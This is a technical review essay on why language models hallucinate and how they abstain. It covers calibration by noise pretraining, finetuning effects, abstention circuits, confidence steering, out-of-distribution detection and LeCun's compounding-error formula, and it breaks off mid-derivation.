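Cheon and Paik (2024), of the South Korean university KAIST, taught image classifiers a suitable constant prediction before showing them any real data. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, they first trained the classifiers on random noise with random labels. They drew both afresh at every step, so the classifiers could learn only that each of the ten classes was equally likely. The classifiers' confidence fell towards 10%, and Cheon and Paik then trained them normally on CIFAR-10.

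Before this warm-up, the networks were often highly confident even though they had learned nothing. After the warm-up and normal training, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did in networks trained without the warm-up. They were also less confident about pictures of house numbers, which made those pictures easier to detect as unfamiliar. Calibration improved at every network depth and amount of training data that Cheon and Paik tried. However, house numbers are a fairly easy test. Hein and colleagues' noise training also worked on them but failed on the more closely related photographs.

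*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026. KAIST's press release, *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, links overconfidence at the start of training to hallucination in generative AI and names generative AI as a likely application. In the 2024 preprint, though, Cheon and Paik tested no language models. Their networks had two to six layers of 256 units and trained on at most 32,000 images. They acknowledge the small scale but expect the method to work for any model that outputs probabilities, including text generators.

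The method may not transfer so easily to language models. Its benefit was largest for deep networks with little training data, whereas language models train on enormous amounts of text.
Low confidence also has a different effect when a model generates text. Software can easily interpret a classifier's output as "unknown" if each of ten classes gets 10%, but sampling from a language model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability produces gibberish. Training would still have to teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

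The best constant prediction for a language model is also unhelpful, because it is the frequency of each token in the training text. A model that fell back on it completely would output common words and punctuation, whatever the prompt. To produce a plausible false birthday, the model has to recognise that the question is about birthdays.

### Default answers in language models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues studied this kind of partly familiar question in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They further trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on questions and answers. They then tested it on questions of the same form, some of which needed facts that the base model hadn't learned.

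Kang and colleagues expected the model to fall back on a "blind guess", which they define in almost the same way as the best constant. The difference is that the sum covers only $D_{\text{unf}}$, the unfamiliar examples in the further training:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$, or the rule for rewarding answers to it. Training on a familiar question can build on the base model's useful associations between the question and its answer. If the question is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. For example, if the training data always gave people's birthdays as dates, even for people the model knew nothing about, the model would learn to answer such questions with a date.

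They tested the idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were split evenly between B and C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards predicting each letter with 25% probability, and the model trained on the second moved towards 50% each for B and C. Both models still favoured the correct letter on familiar questions.

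The experiment on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, bears more directly on abstention. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, Kang and colleagues took 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They then trained three models:

- The first learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
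- The second learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and to give the correct answer to the rest. On less familiar test questions, it increasingly answered "I don't know".
- The third saw "I don't know" just as often, but without any link to unfamiliarity. Its tendency to abstain didn't depend on how familiar the question was.

Developers who add abstentions to the training data therefore need to attach them to questions that the particular model can't answer, and they have to find out which questions those are before they choose the labels.

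Training with rewards had a similar effect. In the MMLU version, a correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, and the model could also abstain. A random guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was better, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained.

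Longer texts are harder because a biography can mix facts that are familiar to the model with facts that aren't. Developers can train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, but it can also make mistakes about unfamiliar facts. If its training data contain unfamiliar claims with high scores, it learns to score such claims highly, and the language model then learns to invent more of them. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the reward model on scored answers from the same base model. That model's answers about unfamiliar subjects tended to be wrong and receive low scores, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

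On biographies, 47% of the claims were true after training on example texts alone. Further training raised this to 53% with a standard reward model and 64% with the more cautious one. For film and book plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the cautious reward model generally gave fewer details about unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model trained only on example texts described a small yellow dog and its owner. The cautious model described a series of short films with puppets, which is much closer but still not quite right.

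These experiments are good evidence that further training can change what a model does when it lacks an answer. They don't show how well this works in a general assistant, since each model was trained for one kind of task. Kang and colleagues also note that their explanation covers completely unfamiliar questions better than the many real questions for which a model has some of the relevant information but not enough.

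### What noise and shuffled text do inside a transformer

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, looked for meaningful internal activity when a transformer's input had no meaning. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate another network's internal vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength for this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers call the directions "concepts" because many respond mainly to one recognisable kind of input.

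In the first experiment, Suresh and colleagues fed 1.3 million images of pure noise to CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with captions. They trained a separate autoencoder on the internal vectors from each layer to extract concepts. To interpret each concept, they ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through the model and collected the 16 that activated it most strongly. They counted a concept as interpretable if the labels of those photographs were sufficiently similar in meaning.

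Many concepts passed, although the autoencoders had been trained only on noise. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, so the experiment could identify only concepts that matched ImageNet categories. Some concepts also affected the model's output. When Suresh and colleagues added the direction for one of these concepts to the internal vectors for 32 unrelated images, the model's top label changed to the concept's label for all 32. They found such concepts mainly in the early and middle layers.

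It isn't clear how much meaningful content the model represented when given noise. CLIP's internal vectors are organised by meaning, so a direction could group photographs by subject even if noise activated it only weakly. The concepts also depended partly on the autoencoder. When Suresh and colleagues retrained the autoencoders with different random starting points and settings, two sets shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers.

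In the second experiment, the researchers trained autoencoders on ordinary images and text, then scrambled the inputs. They shuffled image patches for CLIP and chunks of 1 to 30 words for Pythia-160m, a very small language model. Scrambling increased the number of active concepts, most strongly in the middle layers, and smaller pieces had a larger effect. An average of 38 extra concepts became active at layer 6 with the smallest image patches, and 81 at layer 9 with individually shuffled words.

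Suresh and colleagues interpret this as the model imposing structure on inputs that lack it. The autoencoders may also account for part of the increase. They were trained to represent the model's internal vectors for normal inputs with few concepts, so they might need more concepts to represent unusual vectors, regardless of how the model uses those vectors.

The third experiment measured hallucination, but the inputs were ordinary articles. Gemma 2B-IT, a chat model with about two billion parameters, summarised 1,006 of them. A separate model scored each summary from 0 to 1 by how much of it the article did not support. Suresh and colleagues then tried to predict the score from the concepts active in Gemma while it processed the article.

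The best predictions came from layer 11, where the concepts accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores on articles not used to fit the predictor ($R^2 = 0.271$). Predictions of whether a score was above or below the median were 73% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from layer 18 were no better than chance. The input therefore contained some warning of a bad summary before the model had generated any of it, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

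Suresh and colleagues also took the 16,384 concepts at layer 11 and set the ten most closely linked to hallucination to zero. In the 252 articles with the worst summaries, roughly a quarter of the total, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this improvement may come from selecting the worst cases, since any change that produces a new summary is likely to improve on an exceptionally bad one. The new average was still high.

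The three experiments don't directly connect noise to hallucination. CLIP received noise but wrote no text, Pythia received shuffled words but no one scored its statements, and Gemma hallucinated about normal articles. The experiments suggest that transformers process meaningless input using many of the same internal features as meaningful input, which would make fluent nonsense easier to produce. They don't show how often a chat model would respond to random characters by inventing an answer rather than asking the user what they meant.

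### Glitch tokens

Some tokens in a language model's vocabulary, called glitch tokens, cause strange outputs even in an otherwise ordinary prompt. The usual explanation is that developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username or fragment of code may be common enough in the first collection to get its own token, but so rare in the second that the model barely learns a vector for it.

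The best-known examples come from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model that the company has since withdrawn. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "Distribute". When asked what was known about "TheNitrome", it began describing curry. It correctly identified Nitrome as an independent game studio when the name was written with a space after "The", which changed the tokens. The model had the relevant knowledge but failed to retrieve it when given the unusual token.

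Yuxi Li and colleagues catalogued these failures in 2024 and found them in several other models. Llama-2-13b-chat changed the German word "wurden" to "werden" when asked to repeat it, and Mistral-7b-Instruct repeated "}}^" as "^^^^". Other outputs repeated the question or contained insults. Only some of these outputs are hallucinations in the sense of plausible falsehoods, though the description of curry is fluent and has nothing to do with the question.

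Glitch tokens are specific to a vocabulary and model, so old examples may not work on current systems. A new vocabulary can remove them and introduce others. Developers can search for such tokens in advance because a vocabulary is a finite list, but it isn't practical to check every unfamiliar sentence that users might write.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A system could check whether the input is unfamiliar before deciding whether to use the model's output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this on models trained for summarisation and translation. They first tried perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a model finds a text. For an output of $T$ tokens, it is

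$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the input and $y_{<t}$ is the output before token $t$. If perplexity were a good warning sign, it would be higher when the input was unfamiliar.

When a summarisation model trained on BBC news was given CNN articles, a common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. Perplexity measures how predictable the output is to the model, so a useless stock sentence like this can have a very low perplexity. If each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. A useful summary has many possible wordings, so its tokens might have a typical probability of 0.4, which gives a perplexity of 2.5.

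Ren and colleagues got better results from the model's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors for all the tokens in an input to get a single vector $z$, and measured its distance from the training inputs:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector for the training inputs, and $\Sigma$ describes how those inputs vary. Dividing by this variation makes a difference count for more in directions where the training inputs vary little. The researchers then subtracted the input's distance to a broad collection of web text, measured the same way. This relative distance is high when an input resembles general web text more than it resembles the training data. They also trained a simple classifier on the same averaged vectors to distinguish the training data from the web text.

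The table shows how well each method separated other documents from BBC articles. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Documents | Perplexity | Relative distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
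| Casual chats | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity helped somewhat to identify Reddit stories and conversations as unfamiliar, but it did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident about its summaries of those articles than of BBC ones. The classifier separated the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the BBC ones almost perfectly, so the model's internal vectors contained information about the change of source that its output probabilities didn't reflect.

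Translation from English to French gave a similar result. Perplexity scored between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets, while the classifier scored above 0.8 on eight of them. On the ninth, a set of legal texts, every method scored close to chance or worse. Ren and colleagues suggest this happened because the legal texts shared so much vocabulary with the training data.

These models were specialised, so it was fairly clear which texts were outside their training. Current chatbots train on news, forums, legal documents and much else, which makes an unusual source less useful as a warning of a bad answer. Models can also handle some unfamiliar sources, and one trained on BBC articles may summarise many CNN articles well. Ren and colleagues found that perplexity was a reasonable guide to quality on familiar kinds of input, but that combining it with their distance measure worked much better when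 the kind of input changed.

Checking whether an input is unfamiliar can also miss ordinary hallucinations. The question "What is Ada Quill's birthday?" has familiar words and a familiar form, as do many questions with false premises. A detector that compares whole inputs with the training data could accept the birthday question even if the model had never learned the date. To catch that case, a system needs a signal of whether the model has learned the fact.

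## Internal signals of not knowing, and why models answer anyway

A model that outputs a false birthday may contain no signal that it never learned the date, or it may contain one that has too little effect on the next token. The title of a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, is fairly optimistic. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) counts that paper among the studies that calibrate a model's confidence from the outside. But a researcher may be able to extract a useful confidence score from a model that doesn't use that information when it generates a reply, so later work has looked at what happens inside the model.

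### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, the tool that Suresh and colleagues applied to noise. They found directions in a model's internal vectors that indicate whether it recognises an entity, that is, whether it can recall facts about it. They consider this recognition a key part of the mechanism behind hallucination. According to a later forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, they studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and both observed and intervened on these directions, but only in English.

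The post also summarises a related finding from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which examined the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. That model declines to answer by default. When a name activates internal features for "known entities", those features suppress the default, and tokens that begin an answer can then get the highest logits. An unknown name like Ada Quill should leave the default in place.

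This circuit can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. The features suppress the default, and the model outputs a plausible date even though it has no birthday to recall. This could explain DeepSeek-V3's false birthdays for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many papers that probably don't mention his birthday, but that is a guess because nobody has traced those replies inside the model. The same account predicts that models will tend to give false answers about Einstein's third wife, since few names are more familiar than Einstein's.

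A model can also recognise a name and still recall the wrong fact about it. The forum post reports that Gemma, when prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the model's recognition features still worked in such cases, so the mechanism operated the same way on false facts as on true ones.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Many questions call for abstention regardless of the names they contain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all post-trained as assistants, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions concern things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. In SQuAD 2.0, their answers aren't in the supplied passage. In MuSiQue, they require information from several documents, one of which is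 missing.

The researchers computed a margin for each question before the model generated anything:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of 17 tokens that begin a deferral, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the rest of the vocabulary. In the Ada Quill example, "March" has a logit of 2.0 and "I" has 1.6, so the margin is 0.4 and greedy decoding begins an answer. Softmax preserves this margin because it is a difference between logits.

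AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a larger margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance. The mean over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.811, and the scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.913. In every model, the margin therefore carried some information about answerability before the model produced its first token.

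Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. The models made the opposite mistake about as often, with the margin favouring abstention on an average of 29% of answerable questions across the models. The rate was 45% for Qwen 9B, so its low rate of unsupported answers came partly from a general tendency to decline.

The information might also reflect the style of a question rather than what the model has learned. Questions about unsolved problems and future events often have a recognisable style, and a model could learn that they usually precede "I don't know" without checking whether it has an answer. Style is less helpful on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions resemble the answerable ones, and the lowest AUROC came from that benchmark.

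The 27% also isn't a hallucination rate. The paper presents two replies in detail as examples of unsupported answering, and neither is clearly a hallucination. One question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can, which is vague but probably true. Another question was which party had many key figures return to the Scottish Parliament, although according to the passage, many of Labour's had not. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return," which corrects the false premise, as a good reply should.

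### Finding the circuit

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position. In every layer, several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, add their outputs to this vector. So does an MLP sublayer, a small network that processes one position at a time. Because the last layer computes the logits from the total, the researchers could split the margin into a contribution from each component:

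$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = (u_{c} - u_{a}) \cdot c_k(x)$$

The vector $c_k(x)$ is the output of component $k$, and $u_c$ and $u_a$ are the output layer's weights for the best answering token and the best abstaining token. The term $\kappa(x)$ contains the remaining terms. A positive $v_k$ pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. The sum is exact only if we hold the model's final normalisation fixed. For the question about multiple sclerosis, one MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27 to a total margin of +7.94.

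To find which components mattered, the researchers first selected 72 to 87 candidates per model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. They multiplied each candidate's output by a gate $G_k$ between 0 and 1, left the model's own weights alone, and trained the gates to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}(2y-1)\,\Delta(x \mid G) - \lambda \sum_k g_k$$

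where $y$ is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, $B$ is the number of questions in a batch, and $g_k$ is the adjustable number that sets gate $G_k$. (The method also limits how much any one $g_k$ can count.) The first term rewards gates that raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The second pushes all the gates open when $\lambda$ is positive and closed when it is negative.

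They trained the gates with $\lambda = 0$ and then continued training from that result twice, once with pressure to open and once with pressure to close. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open, and irrelevant if its gate followed the pressure both times. A label counted only if the component received it in at least eight of ten runs from different random starting points.

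The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components, ranging from 2.0% to 11.8% across models. The sum of the circuit's contributions alone had the same sign as the full margin on 88% of held-out questions.

Commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier, outnumbering the others in the first 60% of the layers in every model. The running total moved towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. It then dropped sharply for those questions, but for questions the model answered wrongly it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers. The researchers conclude that signals for abstention exist but are often too late and too weak to overcome the earlier push towards answering.

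### What the interventions establish

The gate labels depend on whether a component's contribution is higher on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on which way the component pushes. In the paper's appendix example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The method labels it abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that contributes −0.3 on answerable questions and −1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled commitment-promoting, although it pushes towards abstaining in both cases and more strongly on unanswerable questions, where abstaining is right.

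This may explain a result the researchers call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of held-out questions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen components. The removed group evidently included much of what the model used to distinguish the two kinds of question.

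Removing the abstention-promoting components switched models from abstaining to answering on an average of 17.1% of questions and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%, while AUROC fell by only 0.03. The researchers take this as evidence that these components correct the model towards abstention. But Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini account for more than half of the switches to answering. The other eight models switched to answering on an average of 9.2% of questions and to abstaining on 9.5%, so the effect had no consistent direction.

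The researchers also amplified individual components by multiplying their outputs. They amplified commitment-promoting components on answerable questions where the model had abstained, and abstention-promoting components on unanswerable questions where it had answered. The table gives the average share of questions with each error. The last column is calculated from the paper's results for each model.

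| Components amplified | Error measured | No change | 3 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | Abstaining on answerable questions | 32.0% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | Answering unanswerable questions | 29.6% | 19.7% | 26.3% |

Moderate amplification worked in both directions, which is reasonable evidence that these components affect the choice. However, it reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

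The asymmetry in the extreme case may come from how the researchers divided the vocabulary, though they read it as showing that the push towards answering is inherently stronger. At 1,000 times its normal size, one component's output swamps everything else in the running vector, so the model has probably lost most of its information about the question. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining and tens of thousands count as answering, so a model this disrupted would nearly always "answer" by this measure, even if its output were nonsense.

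### Making better use of the signals

More practically, the researchers trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. They compared its accuracy with that of a simpler rule, abstaining whenever the margin was negative.

| Benchmark | Sign of the margin | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 70.7% | 92.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.5% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 70.4% | 77.4% |
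| Average | 69.2% | 81.4% |

The average gain was 12.2 percentage points, and wrongful abstention on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A plain logistic regression on the same contributions gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement came from weighting the contributions differently. The same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit reached about 69%, no better than the margin. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, reached about 55%.

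This is the paper's best evidence that models fail to use information they have. When a model adds up its components' contributions into logits, it loses distinctions that would have helped it abstain. The size of the gain is hard to interpret, because the trained network had labelled examples and a tuned cut-off, while the margin had a fixed cut-off of zero. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose by about 8 points. The gain was also largest on KUQ, where the style of a question may reveal the most. On two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, the network still beat the sign of the margin for all twelve models tested, including two larger ones, by an average of 6.9 points.

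The researchers restrict their claims to unanswerable questions and post-trained models. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a real person was born. They also acknowledge that their 17 tokens may miss some forms of abstention, that the margin only partly captures what happens during generation, and that they haven't worked out what each component does.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

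Kumaran and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, studied the missing case in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They turned SimpleQA's factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them always correct. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 questions in phases 1, 2 and 4, and used only Gemma in phase 3, on 500:

1. The models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and, in a separate prompt, asked the model how likely its answer was to be right.
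2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers changed Gemma's internal vectors to raise or lower its confidence.
4. The prompts told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold.

The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the logits by a temperature that made the probabilities match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o this temperature was 4.1. The adjusted probability from phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2 far better than the alternatives they tried, which were the difficulty of the question, how well Wikipedia articles matched it, and its topic and wording. They modelled the choice as

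$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}$$

where $C$ is the confidence, $T$ is the threshold at which abstaining and answering are equally likely, and $\tau$ controls how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, $T$ was about 77% and $\tau$ about 20 points. By this formula, it would abstain 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, and still 27% of the time at 97%.

Such a soft threshold loses many correct answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. In phase 2 it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. The option to abstain removed 23 wrong answers per 100 questions but also about 34 right ones, and accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%. The prompt encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue. Still, GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a reported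 AUROC of 0.90. Answering only the questions with the highest confidence should have improved accuracy much more, so GPT-4o's abstentions made poor use of the information in its own probabilities.

### Steering internal confidence

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because of a common cause, so in phase 3 the researchers intervened directly. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the low-confidence group's average internal vector from the high-confidence group's, then added the resulting direction to the model's running vector on new questions, or subtracted it.

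Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vector was at most 6% of the size of the vector it changed, and the effect was greatest in the middle layers.

The experiment shows that a change inside the network can control abstention without any change to the output layer. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the ordinary sense, because the two groups of questions were chosen by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. A direction built from that gap should affect abstention even if it has little to do with whether the answer is right. The statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstention towards the answers, but Gemma abstains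 exactly when the abstention option has the highest probability, so the supposed cause is nearly the same thing as the outcome.

Gemma's accuracy supports this doubt. It was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered at the most cautious setting and 53.7% at the least cautious. Those figures imply that it was right on roughly 51% of the extra questions it answered at the least cautious setting. The researchers could predict correctness from Gemma's internal vector just before the answer with an AUROC of only 0.59, although the same vector accounted for 58% of the variation in the model's adjusted probabilities.

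In all four models, the confidence that the model reported in words helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, although it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) similarly argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

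Phase 4 showed that instructions can move the threshold, though models follow them imprecisely. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but when told to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it still abstained half the time at a confidence of 80%. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The results therefore describe how confidence affects abstention in models that do abstain, with a suitable prompt. They come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers leave open whether models that reason at length behave the same way.

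### From unanswerable questions to random characters

In the steering experiment, Gemma abstained on either 7% or 66% of the same questions, depending on the steering, while the softmax and decoding rule stayed the same. This adds to the evidence that having to emit a token doesn't force a model to make a claim.

Both studies give some support to the weaker claim that models have no dependable way to abstain. Part of the problem is missing information, since Gemma's internal vectors barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Models also fail to use information they have, as with GPT-4o's probabilities and the circuit contributions that a small trained network used better than the model's own output did. The architecture does not appear to determine either problem, because the quality of the signals and their effect on the output differed greatly between models that all use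 softmax.

None of this evidence covers incoherent input, because every benchmark used meaningful questions. A string of random characters contains no familiar name, so a default like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku might stay active and make the model decline. But Suresh and colleagues found that scrambled text activated extra concepts inside a small language model, and some of those might suppress the default. Nobody has tested either possibility on these circuits.

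The measurements would need to change as well. A good reply to random characters would be a question about what the user meant, perhaps beginning with "Could" or "It". Neither word is among the 17 deferral tokens, so that reply would count as an unsupported answer under the margin measure. The phase 2 prompt wouldn't help either, because it limits the model's output to a number from 1 to 5.

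## Whether errors compound when emitted tokens cannot be taken back

In ordinary decoding, each chosen token joins the input for every later step, and nothing removes it. This is the basis of a second structural argument against autoregressive models. Even if a model rarely picks a bad token, it has many chances to do so in a long answer, and each mistake stays in the input for the rest of the answer.

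### LeCun's formula

The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leads out of the smaller tree, given that no earlier token did. A correct answer has to stay inside at every step, so the probabilities multiply:

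$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n) = (1-e)^n$$

The last step assumes that every $e_t$ has the same value, $e$. With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.37, and one of 500 tokens with probability 0.007. The probability drops below one half at 69 tokens.

LeCun concludes that autoregressive language models are "doomed". He thinks nobody can make them factual and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His own redesign would predict abstract representations of the world instead of tokens, and plan by searching for actions that meet an objective. The slides give no measurement of $e$. According to the trade publication PPC Land, his slides for a September 2025 seminar added the words "assuming independence of errors" but kept the conclusion. In April 2026, he still held that large language models are not the future of AI, as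 Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports.

The same algebra can support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to ask how many steps a model can complete with a success rate of $s$ if each step succeeds with probability $p$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the task from 69 steps to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

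### Independent errors and a constant rate

The product of the $e_t$ terms holds even when errors depend on each other. The formula also assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, which is false if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model errs on 10% of tokens for one question in ten and never errs on the rest. Its average error rate at the first token is 1%, but about 90% of its 100-token answers are correct, because all its errors fall in the same tenth of the answers.

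Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the formula on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing lists. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. In their own model, small inaccuracies in attention add up across the input, and the output goes wrong only when the total passes a threshold. In one simple case, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

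$$a = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\rho c^2}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is a noise rate. With $\rho = 0.0001$, accuracy is 0.98 at length 50, 0.63 at 100 and 0.04 at 500. A constant error rate that also gave 0.63 at length 100 would give 0.80 at 50 and 0.10 at 500. Accuracy therefore holds up for longer and then drops more steeply. The full formula, which has one more parameter, fitted most of their results well but failed completely in one case. It isn't much comfort to anyone who wants very long answers, since accuracy still tends to zero.

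Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that most tokens are easy. They separate $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, which would be 45 tokens in a 500-token answer. If each of those 45 has a 1% error rate and the others are always right, the answer is correct with probability 0.64, compared with 0.007 if all 500 tokens had that error rate.

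Most of this improvement comes from assuming fewer errors overall. To keep the average at 1% per token, each key token would need an error rate of about 11%, and the probability would then be 0.005, slightly worse than LeCun's. The two-rate formula avoids exponential decay only if $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that it does, but they acknowledge that they haven't fitted their curves to data. A biography with a new fact in every sentence is a counterexample.

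The error rate could also rise during an answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches this with a recurrence in which every earlier error makes the next one more likely. The rate at step $t$ is then about $\bar{q}(1+c)^{t-1}$. If $\bar{q}$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.02, the rate reaches 2.6% at step 50 and 7.1% at step 100. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper doesn't estimate $c$ for any model. If $c$ is positive in practice, LeCun's formula is too optimistic.

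### What a chance of recovery changes

The assumption that matters most is that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose that an answer is either on track or off track. At each step, an answer that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

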